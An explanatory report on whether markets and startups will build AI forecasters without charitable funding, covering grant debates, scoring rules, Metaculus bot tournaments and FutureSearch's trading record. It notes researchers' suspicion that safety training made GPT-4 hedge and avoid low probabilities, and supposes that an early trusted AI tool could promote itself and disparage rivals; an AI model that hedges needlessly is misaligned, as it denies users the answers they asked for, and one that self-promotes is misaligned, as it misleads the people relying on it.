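# Prediction markets and startups as evidence on whether the market will build AI forecasting

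## The funding question and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecaster uses a language model to research a question about the future and return a probability. Startups, investment firms, hobbyists and academics now build them. Meanwhile, Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade contracts on future events, have grown into large businesses. Charitable donors have also paid for forecasting, at first mostly by humans and lately by AI, in the hope that good probabilities will help governments, AI companies and charities make better decisions.

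People disagree about whether donors should keep funding AI forecasters. A grant adds little if companies would build good ones for profit anyway. But if companies will build only the forecasters that make money, and keep the output to themselves, a grant may pay for something that nobody else would supply.

### Finnveden's test for what to fund

Lukas Finnveden makes a careful case for selective funding in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. "AI for epistemics" means using AI to help people form accurate beliefs. Finnveden expects AI eventually to do most of the work of finding facts, making forecasts and spreading information. He also thinks that most of the danger from advanced AI comes from mistakes nobody wants to make. Few powerful people want AI to take over, but in his view many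 of them underestimate the risk that it will. His own estimate of that risk would fall by more than half if he expected them to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

A donor also needs some reason to think the outcome is still open, and Finnveden is less sure of this. Political and self-serving incentives already make people's beliefs worse than current technology allows, and he sees no reason for those incentives to go away. He can imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results, but he can just as easily imagine them using their systems almost entirely for technical research. He concedes that his ability to imagine both may only reflect his ignorance.

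He then asks which projects will still matter in a few years. Some will not, because more computing power will deliver the same gains. AI researchers call this pattern the bitter lesson, meaning that general methods that use more computation tend to outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Scaffolds, the programs that direct a language model's searches, repeated attempts and averaging, may become unnecessary for this reason. Finnveden expects future forecasters to drop the hard-coded steps of the 2024 systems. Other projects will not matter because industry has huge incentives to do them better. His examples are training models on synthetic data and building agents that can carry out long tasks. Both would greatly improve AI forecasters, and AI companies want both for their own reasons.

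Benchmarks are still worth funding, since a hard test can motivate work for a long time and lets outsiders see when models have become good. So is software that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them, because it turns computing power into training data, although Finnveden worried in 2024 that models were not yet quite good enough to make this easy. He also favours demonstrations to AI companies and governments, because they will probably have the strongest models first and he most wants their decisions to be well informed. He would start with the companies because he expects more friction in government. A demonstration can be useful even if its method is soon obsolete.

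Probabilistic forecasting by humans never caught on, so AI forecasts may not either. Finnveden guesses that they will have an easier time, because people already measure AI systems numerically and a system that clearly beats the experts gives a profession a reason to change its habits. His test still depends on predicting what industry will do, and in August 2024 there was little evidence to check such a prediction against. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters (people with a proven record among the most accurate human forecasters) on the institute's own benchmark. It is now harder to justify a grant that aims only at accuracy on questions of that type.

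### The funder, its critics and the replies

The largest donor in this debate is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It had already funded the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, when Benjamin Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting had become an official focus area with two full-time staff. The programme's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions.

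In reply to sceptical comments, Tereick agreed that one should ask why forecasting is not a huge industry if it is so useful, and said his team would ask applicants that question far more often than other grantmakers do. But he did not consider the lack of such an industry conclusive. He said that forecasting from large datasets is already a big business in finance, marketing and sports, while judgmental forecasting, which deals with questions that data alone can't settle, may be a harder problem that everyone is waiting for someone else to pay to solve. He also argued that the programme, at about 1% of the funder's spending, did not need to create a multi-billion-dollar industry to be worth funding.

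Other commenters disagreed about whether paying customers are a fair test. One argued that thousands of organisations depend on information about the future to survive, and would pay for forecasts if they were useful. Another answered that an executive gets only a small share of the gain from a good prediction but all of the embarrassment from a bad one. Someone replied that this does not explain why the owners of those businesses aren't buying forecasts. In the same thread, under Tereick's announcement, the forecaster Eli Lifland wanted forecasting organisations to try to earn money, as a sign that they provide value, but he also put AI forecasting products at the top of the grants that would excite him most. If he is right on both counts, a donor would do best to fund the launch of such products and then see whether customers pay for them.

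Coefficient Giving later issued a *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, planning $8–10 million in grants and setting a higher bar for companies than for nonprofits. It reasoned that AI companies will remove glaring factual errors by default, while subtler errors and biases may persist because they do not hurt sales. The call closed in February 2026. On 25 February the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. EA Funds, another grantmaker, lists forecasting as a supporting area of its new Transformative AI Fund.

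The bluntest case against the spending is *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), posted on the discussion site LessWrong and the effective altruism movement's forum. Its author, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold, estimates that the movement has put nearly $100 million into forecasting and sees no clearly better decisions as a result, whereas money for other causes has freed hens from cages and saved people from malaria. The post argues that if forecasts were valuable, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions. According to the post, it went to platforms and tools instead, and the market would have paid for the platforms anyway.

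The post combines two objections that a donor should keep separate. One is that forecasts do not improve decisions, in which case nobody should fund them, even if industry funds very little. The other is that private money would have built the platforms anyway, which is an objection to the grants even if forecasts are extremely useful. Most of the replies address usefulness. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, denied having received millions in grants, and the post's author accepted the correction. Its representative agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, and thought Polymarket could take over most of what public platforms do. But they added that many informative markets would never attract enough trading to be reliable. A staff member of the charity Founders Pledge, also commenting on the forum version, doubted that any important institution outside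 finance would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. If a small edge were so useful, good human forecasters would earn much more than they do. On this view, funding should go toward getting institutions to regularly state and check their judgments.

The fullest defence of such grants came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which partly depends on them, in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. The chief executive argues that decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how far a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. Markets also give weak incentives to forecast distant or improbable events, and they discourage traders from sharing their reasons. The chief executive compares the institute to public-interest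 research groups such as Our World in Data, whose effects are also diffuse, and admits that forecasting research has had far less impact than its supporters hoped. Much of the evidence for its influence on AI companies and governments is confidential, so outsiders have to take that part on trust, though the argument about what markets leave out is easier to check.

One argument for grants is that forecasts are a public good, meaning that they benefit many people who never pay for them. AI strengthens this argument. Markets and contests exist largely because human forecasters are scarce and want money or prestige. Competition gives them a reason to hide their thinking, and profit draws them to whatever people like to bet on. AI forecasters are cheap and work on whatever their owner chooses. A donor could direct them to hard questions, such as the order in which dangerous and protective AI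 capabilities will arrive. The donor could also pay for the extra work of laying out sources and reasoning, and publish everything. Publication matters because people committed to a bad plan rarely look for evidence against it. The argument is weakest on accuracy, because AI forecasters have built their record mostly on questions that resolve within months, and the questions in this proposal are closer to research projects. A sceptic can add that if AI makes such work cheap, donors can wait.

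Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) gives donors a narrower role. As AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Forecasting is one of the easier cases because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. According to the article, investors are probably already willing to fund it, and the most useful near-term spending is on data infrastructure. The article also argues that it matters who builds the tools, since a mediocre product that wins trust early could promote itself and disparage its rivals. A less wealthy organisation with better incentives could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building its own.

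These disagreements leave four questions that evidence can help to settle:

1. Are profit-seekers building accurate AI forecasters?
2. On which kinds of question are they accurate: short-term events that people bet on, or distant, unlikely and conditional ones as well?
3. Who gets to see the forecasts and the reasons behind them?
4. Would the work exist without grants?

### Prices and scores

Answering these questions requires knowing how to read a market price and how to measure accuracy. A contract on a prediction market pays a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 63 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to collect 70 cents on average and would buy, while one who puts it at 55% would sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, and observers read a price of 63 cents as a probability of 63%.

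A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. When liquidity is low, meaning that little money can change hands before the price moves, one modest trade can shift the apparent probability by several points. Fees make small corrections unprofitable. Errors can also persist when the event is far off. Suppose an event ten years away has a true chance of 1%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 3 cents. A trader who spots the error can pay 97 cents for the opposite contract, which is worth 99 cents on average, for a gain of about 2% over the decade. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a savings account does better, so traders have little reason to correct the price and it can stay three times too high.

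The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If the event does not happen, the 70% forecast scores 0.49.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a simpler rule that lacks this property. The rule awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. If they are forecasting whether a die will land on six, and believe the chance is about 17%, they average 0.72 points by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

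Even a proper score means little by itself, because questions differ in difficulty. Anyone can score almost perfectly on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The blogger Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that one can only compare forecasters with each other. Metaculus does this for AI and human teams with a head-to-head score, in which zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means that the first forecaster did worse. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to the actual outcome. If the first gave 40% and the second 50%, the first scores 100 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about −22.

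If the event had not happened, the same two forecasters would have given 60% and 50% to the actual outcome, and the first would have scored about +18. If the true chance was 50%, the two results average to −2, so a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points on such a question loses about two points on average. For comparison, Metaculus (2026) recorded a score of −1.25 for its best bots against its paid professionals. Bots here are programs that enter tournaments without a person making each decision.

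Logarithmic scores also penalize overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if right and loses an extra 230 points if wrong, whereas no single Brier score can exceed 1.

On numeric questions, such as how many cars a company will deliver, the forecaster submits a curve of probabilities, and the score uses the curve's height at the true value instead of a single probability. Metaculus caps the gap between two forecasters' scores at 691 points on yes-or-no questions and 408 on numeric ones. Given the limits Metaculus sets on how high and low the curves can go, the 408-point cap makes sense only if it halves the numeric result. A forecaster whose curve is four-fifths as high as a rival's at the true value would then score about 11 points lower than the rival, instead of 22.

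Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.01, and luck on individual questions has a much larger effect. They would need roughly 340 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

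Researchers can avoid waiting for so many new events by pastcasting, which means testing a forecaster on events that have already resolved while hiding everything published afterwards. This risks leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster anyway, for instance through a news article that its publisher updated after the event. Halawi and colleagues (2024) limited their system to a few websites with reliable dates, which, as Finnveden notes, excluded most of the web. The data infrastructure that Forethought wants donors to consider includes language models trained only on text from before a strict cutoff date, which would not have seen the answers in training. Such models would still need dated articles to read, and mistaking a new article for an old one can give away the result, which is worse than losing a little evidence by mistaking an old article for a new one.

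## Academic systems and the Metaculus bot tournaments

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley built the first AI forecaster that came close to a crowd of experienced humans. They described it in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) and released the questions they had used to train and test it. Current models are far stronger, but many bots still work in roughly the same way.

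### How an AI forecaster works

The researchers first asked 14 language models for forecasts without giving them any news. Most had Brier scores close to or worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the human crowds on the sites that supplied the questions.

To do better, the system had to use the news. A language model split each question into smaller ones and turned them into search queries for two news services. For an election, the queries covered campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. A cheaper model then rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discarded the irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. GPT-4 received the 15 most relevant summaries, with instructions to restate the question, argue for both outcomes and weigh the arguments. It then had to check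 its answer for overconfidence and compare it with how often similar events had happened before.

The researchers also fine-tuned a second version of GPT-4, training it further on examples of the work they wanted. They generated 73,632 forecasts, with written reasons, on older questions and kept only those that scored better than the crowd. A reckless forecast can beat the crowd on a single question by luck, so they also threw out forecasts more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's. That left 13,253, of which they could afford to use 6,000. For each new question, the system took three forecasts from each version of GPT-4 and averaged the six, giving outliers less weight.

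The test was a pastcasting exercise with 914 yes-or-no questions, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers spread the simulated forecast dates between each question's opening and its scheduled closing day, because using the day it actually resolved could have leaked information about the outcome. For example, a question about whether SpaceX's Starship will lift off before 1 May resolves early only if the answer is yes.

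The full system scored 0.179, about 70% of the way from a coin flip's score to the crowd's. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4 came from reading the news. The system scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without fine-tuning or news, hardly better than plain GPT-4. It did about as well as the crowd when the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%. It did worse when the answer was becoming obvious, because it seldom gave very low probabilities. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught GPT-4 to hedge. Although the system was weaker than the crowd, a weighted average of one part system and four parts crowd improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146.

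*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) reported a system that could outperform human predictions, and other researchers claimed to have matched superforecasters. Metaculus reviewed these claims in May 2026 and did not accept any of them as conclusive, because they relied on pastcasting, which tests a system on events that have already happened. For example, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). Without a statistical correction to its probabilities, their system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and they did not correct the crowd's probabilities in the same way. Faulty dates in Google's index may also have let the system see articles written after the events. When Halawi tried the system on other questions, the result did not hold up. Even without these problems,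 a gap of 0.002 on 177 questions would be far too small to rule out luck.

Metaculus thought the AIA Forecaster, built at an investment firm, had the best evidence. Its makers found leaked information in only 1.65% of search results. But their live test covered 64 markets, which they said was too few to distinguish the system's performance from that of the market consensus.

### Live tournaments against professionals

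Leakage is impossible in the Metaculus tournaments because nobody knows the answers yet when the bots make their forecasts. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus also put 99 of the questions to ten Pro Forecasters, the top humans it pays to set a benchmark. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

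Metaculus then compares a team of ten bots with the team of Pros. It picks the bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. A team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability curves on numeric questions.

The Pros have come out ahead in all six comparisons. The latest is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December.

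| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

These scores are easier to interpret as probabilities. If every event were a fair coin flip and the Pros always said 50%, a bot team that always said 21% or 79% would average about −20, and one that always said 42% or 58% would average about −1.25. On this scale, the bots' typical error shrank from 29 percentage points to 8 in less than a year. The spring interval is consistent with an error of 15 points, but also with the bots being slightly better than the Pros.

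The bots were probably improving even though their scores fell in early 2025. A simple bot that ran on GPT-4o throughout dropped from 4th of 55 bots to 82nd of 96 in four seasons. Scores may have fallen because Metaculus had begun to ask numeric and multiple-choice questions, which bots handled badly, and because the Pros had had time to practise as a team. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −14.8 on yes-or-no questions. By spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and was ahead by 3.5 on numeric ones, although these samples are small.

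Single bots are weaker than the team scores suggest. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team. In summer, only four Pros beat every bot, and Wilson reports that bots took four of the top ten places in the combined ranking. Adding bots to a team helps only while the added bots are good, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1. The gain from spring to summer could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for progress is the large jump between mid-2025 and early 2026.

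### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

Bots have had more success in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with any human who signs up. In the spring 2026 Cup, two humans finished ahead of a bot from the startup Preseen. Alexander reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A month later, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a bot called laertes was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

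In November, the startup FutureSearch still listed the bot laertes first in the whole field with 1,099 points, and its own bot ahead of the third-placed human with 1,022. A bot therefore won the Cup, though only humans are eligible for the prize money. Laertes also came first in the summer bot tournament, with 5,803 points to FutureSearch's 5,784. FutureSearch's standings give only the account name, so the two wins can't be credited to either companies or hobbyists. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so one win could easily be luck. Humans can still come first, too. A human forecaster, MarcosO, won Metaculus's Market Pulse contest on finance for the third quarter of 2026, after Preseen's bot had beaten every human in an earlier one. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

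ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, has only yes-or-no questions. The institute's software draws half of them from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI. According to a straight-line projection at the time, AI would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, four months before the central estimate. Parity here means that the benchmark results no longer show a difference between the two, which is weaker than showing that they are equal.

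Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market when it overreacts to news, whereas superforecasters can keep their forecasts steady. If so, some of the AI's accuracy on questions taken from prediction markets comes from the traders. The company also had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it conceded that the sample was small. It added that the Pros had won every Metaculus season "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by July, but in the spring results, published in September, the margin had almost disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute had promised a new round with superforecasters for the autumn, which Good Judgment expected to have the same flaw.

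By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general models about six months behind. The Metaculus results support the claim that teams of bots equal top humans, but the case that AI forecasters beat them depends mostly on one Cup. Alexander thinks the open problem is now how far this accuracy carries over to other kinds of question, such as conditional ones, which neither ForecastBench nor the tournaments were designed to measure.

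### Who builds the best bots

Hobbyists have done surprisingly well. In spring 2026, seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three. In the second quarter of 2025, hobbyists and students took the first three places, excluding Metaculus's own bots, just ahead of the startups.

Extra work did not seem to improve scores much either. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and found a correlation of only 0.08 between the time they had spent and their scores, which would mean that time explained less than 1% of the variation. Some of the top ten bots took under 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. But the survey probably understates the value of effort, because 29 of the 39 developers had won prizes and so it mostly compares good bots with each other. Everyone who reported at least 80 hours of work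 won a prize, and most of those who won nothing had spent very little time.

Running a bot is also cheap. According to the same survey, the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for winners in the bottom half. At the higher rate, forecasting all 297 questions in the spring tournament would have cost about $420.

These figures understate what good AI forecasting costs because they leave out what AI companies spent on training the models. A bot's accuracy seems to depend mostly on its model. Metaculus tests this by running in-house bots that share a prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the model they use. The best of these bots finished in the top six in each of the first four seasons and came first in early 2025. A hobbyist could finish near the top by using the newest model with a simple prompt.

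Scaffolds have mattered more since then. The best simple bot came 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. In the autumn tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that new models gain about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold is worth roughly nine months of model progress, with a range of about six to twelve. This estimate may be too high, because the top five bots in any season probably owe some of their lead to luck.

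Differences in the underlying models make the spring ranking less clear as evidence for scaffolds. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while other makers could switch to newer models. Nine of the top ten makers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, while the best Metaculus bot ran on GPT-5.1. Using GPT-5.4 correlated more strongly with score than anything else in the survey, at 0.42, but with 33 factors tested, even that correlation could be due to chance.

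FutureSearch's own pastcasting benchmark, BTF-3, also suggests that the model matters most. The company ran eight models on 2,386 questions. Their combined scores ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.149 for the weakest model, on a scale like the Brier score, where lower is better. FutureSearch's best system, which merges several forecasting runs, reached 0.116. Merging runs therefore improved the score much less than switching from the weakest model to the strongest. Every model already had research tools, so the comparison does not measure the full value of a scaffold.

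So hobbyists need little money because AI companies have already spent a great deal on their models for other reasons. A grant could fund a more accurate scaffold, but a newer model would likely match its accuracy within a year, as Finnveden's test predicts. Companies may still have better forecasters than the tournament results suggest, because a company that can make money by trading has little reason to compete for a share of $50,000. Companies that do enter don't always try to win. FutureSearch's average score in spring would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

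### Who pays for the tests

Much of this evidence depends on donated money. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme, which includes the bot tournaments, offers $175,000 a year in prizes. Metaculus helps cover entrants' model and search costs through donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a partnership with the news-search company AskNews. Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute paid for the review that produced the nine-month estimate. Coefficient Giving had already funded Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

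The AI companies' donations show some interest in seeing forecasting tested. Startups also have commercial reasons to publish their own tests. FutureSearch has released BTF-3's questions and checked for leakage. For example, it asked Claude Opus 5, whose training data ran to May 2026, to pick the winners of that month's Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, along with three other results, and the model got all five wrong. But FutureSearch has an obvious conflict of interest, because it designed the benchmark and ranks its own system first. BTF-3's leaderboard also has no human forecasters, so a buyer who wants to know whether the software beats people has to look at Metaculus or ForecastBench.

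## Forecasting startups and investment firms

FutureSearch, the startup behind BTF-3, gives mixed evidence on whether AI forecasting would get private funding without donors. Dan Schwarz, formerly Metaculus's chief technology officer, founded it in August 2023 with Lawrence Phillips, who had led Metaculus's AI team. Six of the ten team members FutureSearch lists used to work at Metaculus. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $606,600 to build a free public benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events, according to Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* (2024). A seed round of $5.79 million followed. The Lifeboat Foundation dates it to December 2024, while Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?* (2026) cites a filing that dates the first sale to 20 November. Investors put in more than nine times as much as the donor, but they did so eight months later, and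 most of the team had already worked on forecasting at Metaculus, which had donor funding.

FutureSearch's main product is a forecaster that anyone can use online. When Alexander asked it whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, it took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources. The company also sells research services to AI companies, according to Exa. FutureSearch's documentation shows customers how to have Claude pick 55 prediction-market questions, forecast them in about ten minutes and rank the possible trades by expected return. Forecasts stay private unless the customer publishes them, according to the company's *The shared world model behind every forecast*.

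### How FutureSearch looks for mispriced contracts

In February 2026, FutureSearch published a program that looks for contracts on Kalshi whose prices seem wrong. It ranks about 3,500 open events by trading volume and takes at most two contracts per event. It drops contracts priced below 3% or above 97%. It also drops contracts that resolve within ten days, because people close to an event often know more than a researcher can find online.

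A language model then screens the remaining contracts for about a cent each. It rejects questions where insiders probably know the answer, such as who wins a reality show that has finished filming, and questions where a bettor could influence the outcome. It also rejects questions about sports and cryptocurrency, where specialist traders have statistical models, injury reports or transaction data that the program lacks.

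Six research agents search the web for each remaining question. The first establishes the current situation. The other five then work in parallel on how often similar events have happened, what will most affect the outcome, what experts and other markets forecast, the strongest case that the price is too low, and the strongest case that it is too high. Gemini makes one forecast from this research, Claude Opus makes two, and the program takes the median, so Gemini's forecast becomes the final one only when it falls between Claude's two. This costs about $0.60 a question, or roughly $90 for the 153 questions in the run of 26 February. Because one agent looks up other prediction markets, some of the program's accuracy may come from the traders on them.

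A disagreement with the market can be partly about what has already happened. Kalshi's traders gave xAI a 50% chance of having the top-ranked AI model at some point in 2026, and FutureSearch gave it 78%. One of the two Claude forecasts relied heavily on reports that xAI had already held first place in January, with about a 60% chance that this counted under Kalshi's rules. The largest disagreement in the run was about whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February. The market put the chance at 6% and FutureSearch put it at 45%. The month had only two days left, so the ten-day rule should arguably have excluded the question.

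According to FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026), the company tested the forecasts by dividing an imaginary $100,000 equally among 24 contracts. It "bought" only what was for sale on Kalshi at acceptable prices, so it could spend only about half the money. About 31% of the money went into four positions that favoured Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico for the Democratic Senate nomination in Texas, although the company had thought the range of topics would protect it from being wrong about any one of them.

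### The trading record

FutureSearch promised to report whether the portfolio made money, and it did. These are the results that FutureSearch (2026) had published by mid-August:

| Portfolio | Period | Return | Settled trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, simulated | 26 February to 11 August 2026 | +49.8% | 44 won, 39 lost |
| Kalshi, real money | 9 June to 11 August 2026 | +5.9% | none |
| Polymarket, simulated | 24 April to 11 August 2026 | −19.6% | 24 won, 21 lost |
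| US shares, simulated | August 2025 to August 2026 | +27.5% (S&P 500: +23.5%) | not applicable |

Most of the simulated profit on prediction markets came from one trade. FutureSearch estimated an 87% chance that Chong Won-oh would win the Seoul mayoral election, while the market price implied 90%. Contracts against Chong therefore looked slightly cheap, and the system spent about $2,960 on them. Chong lost, and the trade made $26,609, or 88% of the two simulated portfolios' combined profit. If the true chance was 87%, a trade like this would earn about $890 on average, so nearly all of the gain was luck.

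FutureSearch lost all four settled trades in which its forecast differed from the market price by more than 30 percentage points. For example, it lost $4,223 after giving Andy Burnham a 42% chance of becoming the UK's prime minister in 2026, when traders gave 88%. Four trades are too few to prove much, but they are a reason to suspect that a very large gap often means the forecaster has missed something. The published list of positions leaves out the largest trades from February, including those on Texas, so readers can't trace how the first portfolio performed.

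For the share portfolio, FutureSearch forecast each S&P 500 company's revenue, profit margin and payouts through 2035. It then bet on the companies that looked most undervalued in each industry and against those that looked least undervalued. It sold these forecasts as a product called Stockfisher, which it no longer updates. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reported an annual return 21 percentage points above what the market's movements would explain, as of May 2026. By August the figure was 10.9 points, before trading costs. Adjusted for volatility, the portfolio had by then done slightly worse than the index.

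These results are weaker than the ones Alexander heard about at a conference earlier in the summer. A founder, apparently from FutureSearch, said the company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

In February, FutureSearch wrote that profit or loss would measure its accuracy with "no ambiguity". Its later *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) is more careful, noting that profit also depends on when a trader buys and sells, how much they stake, what fees they pay and whether the other side has inside information. For example, FutureSearch's Kalshi and Polymarket portfolios each won 53% of their settled trades, yet one gained half its value and the other lost a fifth.

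### Is the startup's lead shrinking?

Benchmarks measure accuracy more directly. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested FutureSearch's system on BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025, using web pages saved at the time. The system had a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for the best single-model agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Being ten percentage points off on every question would raise a forecaster's Brier score by about the same amount as that gap.

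Anyone could get nearly half of this lead by averaging two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with one each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, a combination that scored 0.125. By the researchers' figures, those four runs would cost about $1.64 a question, compared with $1.68 for FutureSearch's system. The researchers, who all work at the company, also warn that they may have overfitted the system, meaning they tuned it to these particular questions.

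The rest of the lead seems to come partly from thinking about how a forecast could go wrong. This was among the three most prominent features in 38% of the system's explanations, compared with under 10% for the single-model agents. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 30%, because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes without holding them. FutureSearch's system gave it 70%, because Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and its government would want an accomplishment to present there. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened.

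The lead is smaller on BTF-3, the newer benchmark. In a question-by-question comparison, FutureSearch (2026) found a gap of 0.005 between its system and Claude Opus 5, the best single model. Before testing Claude Opus 5, the company reported a lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8 on a smaller version of the benchmark. At another point, it described the gap to the best single model as about 0.0024.

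FutureSearch's lead over the best available model has therefore roughly halved since April, although the questions and the systems have both changed. Its lead over an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, grew from 0.010 to 0.016, probably because its system now uses runs of Claude Opus 5. A better model improves the startup's forecasts, but it also improves the forecasts everyone else can get without the startup. Claude Opus 5 may have had an unusual advantage on this test, because its training data ran closest to the dates of the questions and included more of the recent news.

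Alexander expects AI companies to copy these products, because the startups have little to protect them and he sees no reason ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't offer the same feature. FutureSearch's own experiments partly support this. GPT-5.5 forecast better in its maker's standard agent software than in FutureSearch's, by 0.009, though at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well in both at high effort, and better in FutureSearch's at maximum effort. FutureSearch still has its methods for combining runs and for making forecasts on related questions consistent, but the consistency method improved nine agents' forecasts by only 0.0003 to 0.0031.

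### Other startups

Investors have kept funding forecasting startups anyway. Mantic, a London company co-founded by a former Google DeepMind researcher, raised $4 million from investors including the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*. Mantic wants to help business and political leaders anticipate supply-chain disruptions, geopolitical shocks and competitors' moves. Preseen, whose bot did well in the Metaculus Cup, was still in closed testing when Alexander wrote about it.

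Lightning Rod Labs sells custom models that it trains on its customers' data or public sources. Its own forecasting model is far smaller than the leading models. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* reports that this model scored 0.199 on 251 live Polymarket questions, against 0.207 for GPT-5. The questions were open on 25 July 2025 and due to resolve within a month, which rules out leakage. But 251 questions are probably too few to tell whether the 0.008 gap is due to luck.

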